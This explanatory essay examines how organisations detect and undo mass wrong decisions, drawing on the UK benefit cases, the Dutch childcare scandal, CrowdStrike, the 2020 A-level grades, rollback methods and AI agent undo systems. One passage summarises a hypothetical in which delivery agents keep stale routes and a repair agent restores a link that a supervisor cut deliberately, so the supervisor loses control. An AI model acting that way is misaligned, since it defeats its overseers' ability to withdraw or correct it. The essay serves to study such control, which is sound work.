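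Most real delays include both the time checkers take to recognise a flaw and the time managers take to act on it. Suppose that after the checkers recognise the flaw, managers take ten days to accept the finding and stop the model. At 20,000 decisions a day, the model makes 6,000 wrong decisions before the checkers recognise the flaw and 4,000 afterwards. At 200,000 a day, it still makes 6,000 before, but 40,000 afterwards.

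### Child Benefit and the flights home

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began a large search for parents who had moved abroad but still received the money, using Home Office records of air passengers. It suspended each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof that the family lived in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that, according to HMRC, staff made each suspension, not an automated system. But every suspension began with the same kind of data match, so they still form a single class.

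The records had known flaws. They included people who had booked a flight and then cancelled the trip, and they missed the return of people who flew out but came home by ferry, by train or over the land border with Ireland. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for evidence that parents still had jobs in the UK before any payments stopped, and this removed 12% of the matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to make this check, so it moved the check to the end of the process.

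The travel data also changed, covering five years instead of 12 months. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of families that matched was about the same as before.

The pilot therefore tested a safer process than the one HMRC went on to use, so it could not reveal the flaws HMRC introduced afterwards. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 families in the pilot and found 61% of them ineligible. This was a better rate than its other Child Benefit checks achieved, and HMRC took it as a good reason to expand.

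The rollout began slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. HMRC then opened more each week, from about 1,400 in the week of 15 September to 5,200 in the week of 20 October. It handled 85 calls from families in the week of 11 August and 1,486 in the week of 6 October, but as a share of open enquiries, calls rose only from 10% to 12%. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act. Total complaints about Child Benefit had not risen, so an official who watched only that figure would have seen nothing unusual.

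The delay here looks much more like a sampling delay than a fixed one. HMRC had opened about 13,600 enquiries by the time it saw the problem. At the pace of the first seven weeks, opening that many would have taken most of a year. If roughly that many enquiries were needed to produce enough calls for HMRC to notice, opening them faster led to an earlier discovery but barely changed the number of wronged families.

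Geography probably also helped expose the flaw. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes reports from hundreds of households in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin Airport, followed by reports from across Britain. People can see a common cause more easily when their neighbours have the same story. A flaw that hit the same number of people at random across the country might have taken longer to find.

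But HMRC took time to respond, and the high volume did cause harm during the delay. HMRC did not stop opening new enquiries until the end of October. In the two weeks from 13 October it opened about 9,800 more, roughly two-fifths of the total. At the earlier pace, it would have opened fewer than 600 in two weeks.

HMRC eventually confirmed that about 14,000 of the 23,794 families in the first rollout (59%) were eligible. The figure may be slightly too high, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

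### Carer's Allowance and the missing average

The debts that Sayce investigated show the effect a fixed delay can have. Carer's Allowance paid £83.30 a week in 2025 to carers who earned no more than £196 a week. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole week's allowance. The law let officials average fluctuating earnings over a cycle of work, five weeks or another suitable period. A carer who earned £220 one week and £150 the next averaged £185, so could have kept the allowance for both weeks.

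In practice, officials hardly ever did this. Sayce found that the department's internal guidance conflicted with the law and was so restrictive that several staff had never seen a case that qualified. The department therefore told carers to repay money that the law might have let them keep. Sayce traced the restrictive instructions to 2020, but the UK Government's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026) dates the faulty guidance from April 2015 to September 2025. The government expects to review over 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers.

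If those carers were spread evenly over the ten years and five months, the guidance affected about 200 more each month. If the department had corrected the guidance after one year, it would have had to repay about 2,400 carers. The delay has also made the total harder to work out, because the department may no longer have records of some older cases and will have to ask those carers to come forward.

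The delay came despite repeated warnings. Centre for Care (2026), a research centre, lists whistleblowing as far back as 2010, internal audits in 2017 and 2019, and reports by a parliamentary committee and the National Audit Office. Many of these concerned overpayments in general rather than the wording of the guidance, but the department would probably have found the problem with the guidance too if it had followed them up properly. When Sayce asked for four internal audit reports written between 2016 and 2024, the department could supply only two.

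The department also received automatic alerts from tax data when a carer's earnings appeared to exceed the limit, but until recently it looked at only about half of them, because that was enough to meet its savings target. Carers who knew about the data link and heard nothing assumed that they were following the rules, so their silence was poor evidence that the system was working.

Twice as many carers with irregular hours would probably have meant about twice as many wrong debts. The delay depended mainly on the department's priorities, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where officials also disregarded warnings about unlawful debts. However, Sayce credits the eventual discovery to carers who met, realised that they were not alone, and took their case to journalists and members of parliament. This might have happened sooner if more people had been affected.

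The wrong decisions continued even after the government admitted the mistake. It published Sayce's findings in November 2025 and promised to reassess past cases. In March 2026, the Work and Pensions Committee complained in *Carers Allowance* (2026), a letter to the responsible minister, that the department was still demanding repayments based on the discredited guidance. The detection delay ends only when the wrong decisions stop, and in a large organisation that can happen months after its leaders admit the mistake.

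### A shared error that was mostly not there

Organisations that act quickly on a problem may have to rely on poor estimates of its size. In May 2018, the British health secretary acted quickly, telling Parliament that a computer algorithm had failed to invite an estimated 450,000 women in England to their last breast screening between 2009 and early 2018. Officials cut the estimate to 174,000 the next month and later to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019).

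The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) then found that the algorithm had not caused a failure on anything like this scale. Nearly all the women had received their last screening about three years earlier, because clinics had run the programme that way since the late 1980s, although nobody had clearly stated the age at which invitations should stop. The confusion came from a 2013 document, which said that invitations should continue until the age of 71. The document was based on a misunderstanding of how the programme worked, and officials later applied it even to women who were due for screening before it existed.

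About 5,000 women really had missed an invitation, because staff made errors with two awkward computer systems and an algorithm didn't match the way clinics sent invitations. Many of the others waited anxiously for the results of catch-up appointments, and clinic staff worked evenings and weekends to screen them.

An organisation that wants to detect flaws sooner has to act on weaker evidence, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm. It can limit the harm by requiring less evidence to stop a process than to tell hundreds of thousands of people that it has wronged them. HMRC could have paused new enquiries as soon as the calls surged, before anyone knew the cause, and resumed them a week later if nothing was wrong. Correcting past decisions takes much more knowledge, because someone has to work out which ones the flaw affected.

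## When there are too few people to undo the decisions

After the benefit agency finds its flaw, someone still has to correct 60,000 files. Reversal capacity is the number of decisions that people can re-examine and correct per day. Suppose the agency can spare 50 clerks, fewer than in the earlier examples, and each corrects two files a day. Its reversal capacity is then 100 files a day, so the last family gets its money back after 600 days.

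### Why waiting grows faster than the work

Let N be the number of wrong decisions and μ (mu) the number that the clerks correct per day. If the whole backlog (the wrong decisions waiting for correction) exists from the start, the first family waits 1/μ days, the second 2/μ days and the last N/μ days. Adding these up gives

total waiting time = (1 + 2 + … + N)/μ ≈ N²/2μ.

For the agency, this is 60,000²/200, or 18 million case-days, where a case-day is one family waiting for one day. The average family waits 300 days.

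The clerks' work grows much more slowly than the families' total waiting time. Each file takes one clerk half a day, so 60,000 files take 30,000 clerk-days. If the flaw had affected twice as many families, the clerks' work would have doubled, but the total waiting time would have quadrupled, because twice as many families would have waited twice as long on average.

| Wrong decisions | Clerk-days of work | Days until the last correction | Total waiting (case-days) |
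|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 180,000 |
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 600 | 18 million |
| 600,000 | 300,000 | 6,000 | 1.8 billion |

Multiplying the cost of one correction by the number of files gives roughly the right salary bill for fixing a shared error, but it leaves out the time the families spend waiting.

Preventing wrong decisions therefore reduces waiting more than correcting them faster does. If the flaw had affected 30,000 families, the total waiting would have been 4.5 million case-days. To keep the total that low with 60,000 families, the agency would need four times as many clerks.

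Early detection has a similar effect. By the time the agency finds the flaw, after 150 days, the families have waited 75 days on average, which adds 4.5 million case-days and brings the total to 22.5 million. If the agency had found the flaw after 75 days, the total would have been about 5.6 million, a quarter as much.

The agency can also reduce the waiting by choosing which files to do first. Suppose half the files are easy and the other half take three times as long. If the clerks do all the easy ones first, they still finish after 600 days, but the total waiting falls from 18 million to 13.5 million case-days. However, the average wait for families with hard files rises from 300 to 375 days. If those families are the ones in the worst trouble, the harm to them may outweigh the reduction in total waiting.

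### Finding the wrong cases

The 600-day figure depends on the agency knowing which 60,000 files to open. If it stored each payment with a label such as "bonus", a simple search will find those files. But if it kept only the monthly income the model calculated, a file with a misread bonus looks like one with a high salary.

The model made 3 million decisions in 150 days. If nobody can tell which ones are wrong, the clerks have to reopen all 3 million, which takes 30,000 days, or about 82 years. They would confirm 49 correct decisions for every wrong one they found.

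That is a worst case, and a sensible agency could usually do much better. This flaw only stops benefits, so the clerks can ignore families still receiving money. Suppose the model stopped 240,000 benefits, 180,000 of them rightly. If a clerk can confirm a correct decision in a tenth of the time it takes to correct a wrong one, the whole job takes 780 days, only 180 more than if the agency had known which decisions were wrong.

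This shortcut fails if the flaw can also make a payment slightly too small, because then any file may be wrong. A second AI model could quickly reread all 3 million files, but that would help much less if the evidence is something the files don't contain, such as a pay slip that a family has at home.

An agency can also ask people to come forward, so that it doesn't have to search for them. But some wronged people never apply, and many applicants were not wronged. The Dutch government used this method in probably the best-documented attempt to correct a large class of official decisions.

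### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back what they had already received. The scandal became public in 2018, and in 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims.

Most of the wrong in the scandal came from the law and from officials, although people often describe it as a failure of an algorithm. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, and refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

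The risk model played a smaller part. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how, from 2013, the model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials without explaining the scores. The model therefore influenced whom officials investigated, in a discriminatory way. Officials then made the decisions under rules that would have been just as harsh without it.

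Nobody can say exactly how much of the harm came from the model and how much from officials, but the government's own test for victims covers only the officials' conduct. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists five criteria for finding that the tax authority was biased against a parent. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, asking for too many documents and refusing money over the slightest irregularity. None of the five mentions the model. The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence about how AI systems go wrong, but much better evidence about what happens when a state tries to reverse tens of thousands of decisions.

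### Five years of assessments

The government at first expected several thousand victims. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the recovery, reported to parliament in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025 and that the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 of them as victims.

Every applicant was entitled to a full assessment, in which a case handler reviewed the records year by year and took down the parent's own account. The table combines Palmen's counts with staff numbers from the government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The staff numbers are full-time equivalents at the end of the following January. The count of completed assessments includes about 9,000 applicants who declined one.

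| December | Staff | Applications | Completed assessments | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,092 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| 2022 | 1,460 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| 2023 | 2,122 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| 2024 | 2,320 | 69,251 | 57,479 | 11,772 |
| 2025 | 1,562 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

In 2024, its best year, the organisation completed about 22,600 assessments, roughly 90 per working day. It had more than 2,000 staff, although many did other work, such as handling objections. The benefit agency's 100 corrections a day may therefore be too high an estimate for decisions that are hard to re-examine.

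The organisation tried to help the clearest cases sooner with a quick first check. A computer searched for grounds to pay €30,000, and officials reviewed by hand the cases where it found none, according to a government answer on 1848.nl, a site that collects Dutch parliamentary papers. The check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted as victims, about a third of all victims. Formally, these parents were told only that their case had not been established yet, but they had to wait for the full assessment to get compensation.

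The recovery had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. About €1.7 billion of this was compensation under the two main schemes, which paid a flat €30,000 or, for some parents, a larger sum after a full assessment. The other €5.2 billion included debt repayments, compensation for children and former partners, and funding for help from local councils, as well as overhead. The government expects the total to stay within €11.6 billion.

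Many parents went to court over the delays, but a court order, like a request from a member of parliament, only moves one parent's file ahead of the others. Judges set the organisation a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. The orders came with penalty payments, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry admitted in its July letter that the system had not been "scalable" enough to help so many parents in time, and so had not complied with the law.

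### From one queue to the next

The assessments were almost finished by the end of 2025, but many parents' cases were still open, some because the parents had objected to the outcome. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the organisation closed about 5,600 objections and received about 5,700 new ones, so the backlog rose slightly, to 8,703. Of the objections on which it made a formal decision, it upheld 37% at least in part, usually because of a mistake in the calculation or a year that nobody had assessed.

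The other queue was for damage beyond the standard compensation, such as lost income or the loss of a home. A committee examined each claim, and the ministry estimated that the committee would need another ten to twenty years. In January 2025, an advisory commission recommended replacing this process with two faster routes that share one list of fixed sums, according to Tweede Kamer (2026). On one route, parents enter their claims in MijnHerstel, a government website. On the other, they tell their story to a writer from SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, and the foundation works out an amount.

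In March 2026, the government still thought it could finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. It had already decided that its target of 14,000 settlements a year through SGH was unrealistic and replaced it with a target of 4,650 for 2026.

The next progress report, in September 2026, was less confident. The covering letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) described the government website as gathering pace. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing only about 300 claims a month, when it needed to complete at least 675. Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, cited a newspaper report that parents waited 180 days before SGH took up their claim, in written questions to the government titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging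 bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

Palmen wrote to parliament again on October 12 and blamed both the objections and the damage claims for the pressure on the deadline (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). Two days later, the government was expected to miss the deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Members suggested dealing with the simpler cases first, and Palmen replied that this was already happening.

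### Mistakes in the corrections

People who correct decisions under pressure also make mistakes. In June 2026, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 people who received compensation were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos.

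The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The government treated parents who were sent no letter as victims, because they had no chance to defend themselves. The recovery organisation assumed that the authority's records of its letters were incomplete, so it generally believed parents who said they had received none. NRC's sources said that many of these parents had received letters, and that ministers and senior officials ignored warnings about this. The government's auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records existed and found no reason to doubt them.

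The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings to NRC, but in its July letter it called the account incorrect and incomplete. It argued that the records can prove only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied, and that a parent may also qualify as a victim for other reasons. To find out how many people should not have received money, the ministry would have to repeat every assessment, including the interview. It refused because it thought this barely feasible and had promised victims that they could keep their compensation.

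If NRC is right, about 46% of the people the organisation recognised as victims were not victims. But the ministry's objection is serious, and nobody knows the true number. At €30,000 or more each, 20,000 mistaken payments would have cost at least €600 million.

The first check also wrongly turned away thousands of parents whom the organisation later recognised as victims. A stricter test would have turned away even more, and after treating parents so harshly, the government had good reason to prefer the risk of paying people who were not victims. But that choice made mistakes hard to correct. Reassessing 43,753 people at the 2024 pace would take about two years, and by March 2026 the organisation had only about 33 full-time case handlers left.

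### A simple repair that people had to do by hand

Reversals can overwhelm people even when nobody has to judge who deserves one. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, or more than 100,000 a minute.

The repair was simple. Someone had to start the computer in a special mode, delete one file and restart it. CrowdStrike could correct the file over the internet on a working computer, but many of the affected machines kept crashing at startup before they could receive the correction. On many, a technician also had to type a 48-digit key to unlock the disk, and some companies stored these keys on servers that had crashed too.

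If each repair took ten minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours, or 700 people working for a year. Yet by July 25, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the program that runs on each protected computer) were back online. Thousands of organisations had repaired their computers at the same time, each with its own technicians. Users could see that their computers had crashed, so nobody had to search for the broken ones. Some machines recovered after several restarts.

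Each organisation's recovery time therefore depended mostly on its own backlog. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other airlines recovered much sooner. The benefit agency would have to restore every family's benefits itself, because families cannot restore their own.

### Whether delegation reduces the capacity to reverse

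An agency usually delegates work to AI partly so that it needs fewer people. Suppose a clerk can check 30 incomes a day. The agency would need about 670 clerks to make 20,000 decisions a day by hand. If each clerk can correct two files a day, all 670 would clear the 60,000 cases in about 45 days, but the 50 clerks the agency has kept for corrections would need 600 days.

Even an agency with 670 clerks could assign them all to corrections only if a model kept making the new decisions. If the agency had to switch the model off, the clerks would need all their time to make 20,000 new decisions a day. To free clerks for corrections, the agency might have to let benefits continue unchecked for a while and pay some families who no longer qualify.

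The people who remain may also become less skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres began using AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

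A drop of six percentage points is large enough to worry about and would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. Three months is also a short time for specialists who have each done more than 2,000 examinations to lose a skill.

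The study is evidence that skills might fade, but weaker evidence that they do, and spotting a growth on a screen is very different from reading a pay slip. The loss of staff is a more certain problem, because an agency that delegates to save money usually has to cut staff. Clerks who correct files every week would keep in practice, but an agency with a reliable model will give them few files to correct.

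### Hiring more reviewers

A good objection is that the agency can hire more people when it needs them. Total waiting grows with the square of the number of cases only if capacity stays fixed. If the agency doubles its staff whenever its backlog doubles, the average family waits no longer than before.

Hiring more clerks takes time. Suppose the agency decides to raise its capacity tenfold, to 1,000 corrections a day. If the new clerks could start at once, they would clear the backlog in 60 days, and the total waiting would fall from 18 million to 1.8 million case-days. If the agency needs 180 days to recruit and train them, the original clerks correct 18,000 files in the meantime, and the larger team clears the other 42,000 in 42 days. The total waiting is then about 10 million case-days, nine-tenths of it before the new clerks start. If half the original clerks spend those 180 days training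 the newcomers instead of correcting files, the total rises to about 11.3 million.

Hiring is still well worth it because it nearly halves the waiting, even with the delay. But after 222 days the agency has 500 trained clerks and no backlog left for them to clear. A finance ministry that expects this may approve fewer posts than the families need.

The Dutch organisation grew from 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. During 2023 its staff grew by 45%, but it completed about 14,500 assessments, roughly the same pace as the year before. In 2024 its staff grew by 9% and its output by 56%. New staff may have needed about a year to become productive, although changes in procedure could also explain some of the improvement.

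Hiring also helps only at the stage that is short of people. The Dutch government appoints an independent committee to advise on objections. In late 2025, the committee took an average of 21 weeks to give its advice, down from 28 in 2024. The legal limit for the whole decision is normally 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension. Members of parliament asked why the government did not enlarge the committee. The government answered that capacity was not the only problem, and that it would first try to prevent objections and improve the way files reached the committee.

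Some of the shortages are outside the government. Lawyers who represent many parents at once have become a bottleneck, and about a thousand parents have registered with SGH but taken no further step. SGH also has too few writers to record parents' stories. At the October debate, Palmen appealed to people in the public gallery to volunteer.

The larger gains may come from making each correction simpler, as the fixed sums were meant to do, or from correcting many cases with a single rule or statute. Parents who use the government website can expect an offer after about a month. SGH takes three times as long, but four out of five parents have chosen it.

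## When later decisions depend on the wrong ones

More clerks would restore the 60,000 benefits sooner, but other people may already have acted on the wrong incomes. For example, a mother might earn $2,000 a month and receive a yearly bonus of $1,800. The model adds the two and records a monthly income of $3,800. Using this figure, the housing office removes her family from the list for a subsidised flat, and the tax office bills her $900. She can't pay, the debt appears in her credit file, and her bank refuses her a car loan.

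The housing decision, the tax bill and the loan refusal are dependent decisions, meaning later decisions, made by anyone, that relied on an earlier one being correct. When a clerk corrects the income and restores the benefit, none of the three changes. The housing office is fairly easy to notify because it read the record directly. The bank is harder to notify because it saw only an unpaid tax bill, which doesn't show that a benefit agency misread a bonus.

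### How dependants multiply

Suppose every decision in such a chain, starting with the wrong record, leads to one new decision every 30 days. The total then doubles every 30 days and reaches 32 after 150 days. The original error is one of the 32, so 31 decisions depend on it. Five of these rely on the record directly, ten are two steps away from it, ten are three steps away, five are four steps away and one is five steps away. If the agency notified everyone who had looked up the record, it would reach the people responsible for only five of the 31 decisions.

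The 60,000 families would not have 31 dependants each, because the agency made its mistakes over the whole 150 days and the recent ones have had little time to spread. With 400 mistakes a day and a detection delay of D days, smooth growth at this rate gives

total dependants = 400 × [(30 / ln 2) × (2^(D/30) − 1) − D].

For 150 days this comes to about 477,000 dependants, or roughly eight per family. If the agency had found the flaw after 75 days, it would have wrongly stopped half as many benefits, and the number of dependants would have fallen by almost nine-tenths, to about 51,000.

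The doubling is only an illustration and could not continue for long, because a family has a limited number of dealings with offices and banks, and a careful official will ask for fresh pay slips. If new decisions relied only on the record itself, at a rate of one every 30 days, each error would have five dependent decisions after 150 days, or about 150,000 across the whole class. The true pattern depends mostly on how often organisations reuse each other's conclusions without looking at the evidence. Automation probably makes doubling more likely, because a program that reads an income from a database rarely checks where the figure came from.

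### The domino effect

Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, when they needed programs that could recover from faults. A common method is to save a program's state from time to time, called a checkpoint, and return to it after a fault, called a rollback. This works well for one program, but when several programs exchange messages, one rollback can force others. Brian Randell described this domino effect in 1975, in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted 1978).

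Suppose the benefit agency's program saves its state on the hour and sends the housing office an update at quarter past. The housing program saves at half past and sends an update back at quarter to. At 11:20 the benefit program fails and returns to its 11:00 checkpoint. That checkpoint predates the 11:15 update, which the housing program has already used, so the housing program has to return to its 10:30 checkpoint.

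That cancels the update the housing program sent at 10:45, which the benefit program received before 11:00. The benefit program must therefore go back again, to 10:00. This cancels its 10:15 update and forces the housing program back to 9:30. The two programs keep going back until they reach the start of the day. Because of a fault at 11:20, they lose the whole morning's work, although both saved it every hour.

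In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues divide recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also keep a log. Programs can coordinate their checkpoints so that no saved state includes a message that the sender's saved state doesn't show as sent. A rollback can then stop at the latest common checkpoint. With a log, a program can replay the messages it received and catch up to where it was.

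Neither method helps much with a misread bonus. A housing office, a tax office and a bank do not coordinate their checkpoints, and a landlord has none. Replaying a log repairs a crash, but here it would produce the same wrong income, because the messages about this family were wrong when the agency sent them. Rollback also undoes correct decisions. If the agency restored its whole database to its state 150 days ago, then for each of those days it would cancel 400 wrong decisions and 19,600 right ones.

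### Output that nobody can call back

A rollback can, at least in principle, include a program that has received a message, but not a person who has read a letter or taken cash from a machine. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. Before releasing anything to the outside world, a system usually makes sure that it will never have to roll back past that point, for instance by first storing everything that led to the output. This makes the cash machine pay out slightly later, but the record of the payment will survive a crash.

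This protects the system against losing information, but not against being wrong. A bank can confirm in a fraction of a second that it has stored a withdrawal safely. The benefit agency needs 150 days to find out that its model misreads bonuses, so it would have to hold every letter for 150 days to be sure of never having to take one back. Holding letters for three days would delay them far less and would catch errors that come to light quickly, but it would miss this one.

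### Sagas and the order of undoing

Databases normally treat a task as a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the data until the task ends, which is impractical if the task takes hours or days. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into a saga, a series of smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each take effect immediately. Each Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If the saga fails after step j, the system carries out

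T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

A program that books a trip might reserve a flight, then a hotel, then find that no car is available. It then cancels the hotel, followed by the flight. Compensating actions like these cancellations usually try to undo an earlier step, but that step still happened. The airline may charge a fee, and another traveller may have gone elsewhere because the hotel looked full.

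Sagas avoid long locks by letting others see the result of each step before the whole task has finished, so others can make decisions that depend on that result. The agency can pair "stop the benefit" with "restart it and pay the arrears", but that doesn't correct any decision a tax office based on the income it read before the benefit was restarted.

In *Reversible Communicating Systems*, Danos and Krivine (2004) defined a formal language for programs that communicate and can backtrack. They proved that a program can take back a step if and only if this leads to a causally equivalent past. Roughly, two histories are causally equivalent if they differ only in the order of steps that did not affect each other. A program can therefore undo any action once it has undone all of that action's consequences, even if it has not undone other later steps.

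In the mother's case, the loan refusal would have to be reversed before the tax bill, and the tax bill before the income record. The housing decision could be reversed at any point before the income record, because neither the tax bill nor the loan refusal depended on it.

In practice, an agency should correct the record first and work outwards rather than follow that order literally. The mother needs her benefit now, and if the bank reconsidered while the tax bill still stood, it would probably refuse her again. Even then, the decision is not fully undone while its consequences remain. Working outwards also takes time, because each office has to wait for the one before it. If every office took 30 days to reconsider, a decision five steps from the record would change after 150 days, however many clerks each office had.

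### Undo for AI agents

Engineers are now building these methods into AI agents and have made the most progress with the agent's own state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent decide when to roll back. If its recent steps repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it has since abandoned, the agent can call a rollback tool, give a reason, and return to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The researchers compared it with agents that had neither the tool nor any mention of one in their instructions.

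Both are useful when an agent has gone wrong in its own task and can tell. But restoring an agent can cause problems outside it. If an agent pays a family's rent, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it may pay the rent again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), several studies from 2026 show that agents can repeat outside actions in this way unless the system records which ones it has already sent. One remedy is an outbox, which sends each action only once even if the agent requests it twice.

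Most designs for reversing an outside action are based on sagas. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS (2026) has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep each group of changes. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after the agent has acted, and favours working out how to reverse an action before taking it.

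Experiments support some of these systems, but only under conditions that the benefit agency would struggle to meet. *AgentRewind* needs an environment it can save and restore, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out. Planarian saves local data and records a compensating action for each remote change, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. An agent that returns to an earlier state can also conflict with other agents that have not, which is how Randell's domino effect begins.

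Most systems don't attempt any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works (6%). That count includes restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, saves an agent's entire long-term memory at every change so a user can ask in ordinary words for an earlier version, but it does not try to undo what the agent did to other services.

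According to the survey, a system can trace the effects of a bad record only if it noted, when it took each action, which records that action relied on. With such notes, the benefit agency could list every decision that used a misread bonus. A system called REVISE already does something like this for an agent's own work, recomputing only the parts that a revision has made invalid. Extending the method to a tax office and a bank is harder because both would have to keep compatible notes and be willing to share them.

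### Copies that outlast their source

Correcting a record helps only if the people and programs that relied on it still consult it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which they stop consulting it. A group of AI agents runs deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time, the checkers start keeping old routes to save work. When the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep going there, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions.

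Han and Boyle call a group of agents reversible as long as an authorised supervisor can still take some step J that satisfies

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u.

Here Risk is the worst-case chance of the forbidden effect, such as a delivery to the closed region, and Service is how much useful work continues. The supervisor must have at least one such step at every stage of the group's development. In the example, a gate that refuses any dispatch without current permission would meet this requirement, provided the supervisor tests it while withholding routes still works.

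The proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments yet. It is about withdrawing an ability, not repairing harm, and Han and Boyle accept that learned knowledge and physical consequences may persist.

Still, the retained routes are a good model for what can happen to an income record. If the housing office keeps its own copy, correcting the original doesn't change that copy. Han and Boyle also point out that a repair agent may restore a link that the supervisor cut on purpose, because it detects only that the link is broken. Similarly, ordinary office software that runs nightly and finds two different incomes for one family may overwrite the corrected figure with the old one.

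### England's A-level grades

People can build on a wrong decision within days. In 2020, schools in England could not hold exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to keep overall results broadly in line with previous years. Students received their A-level grades, which decide most university places, on 13 August. Four days later the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm. According to the government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, students would get their teachers' grades instead, or keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher.

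By then universities had used the algorithm's grades to confirm some students and reject others, and students without a place had begun to take vacancies elsewhere. UCAS (2020), the national admissions service, counted 160,000 students in England whose grades had gone up. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice, but about 15,000 had lost their first choice and now met its A-level conditions. Nine in ten of these 15,000 had applied to universities with high entry requirements.

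A medical school can usually fit in one more student, so if the algorithm had misjudged only one, a phone call might have fixed the mistake. It can't fit in everyone who suddenly qualifies, because they all need the same hospital placements. Universities also couldn't take places back from the students who had them. In a letter of 20 August, the universities minister, Michelle Donelan, asked universities to honour every offer that students had already accepted (Donelan, 2020). If students now met the conditions of an offer they had previously missed, universities were to honour it "wherever this is possible", and otherwise to suggest another course or a place the following year. Times Higher Education's *A levels* (2020) reported that students on oversubscribed courses, especially medicine and teaching, would probably have to wait until 2021.

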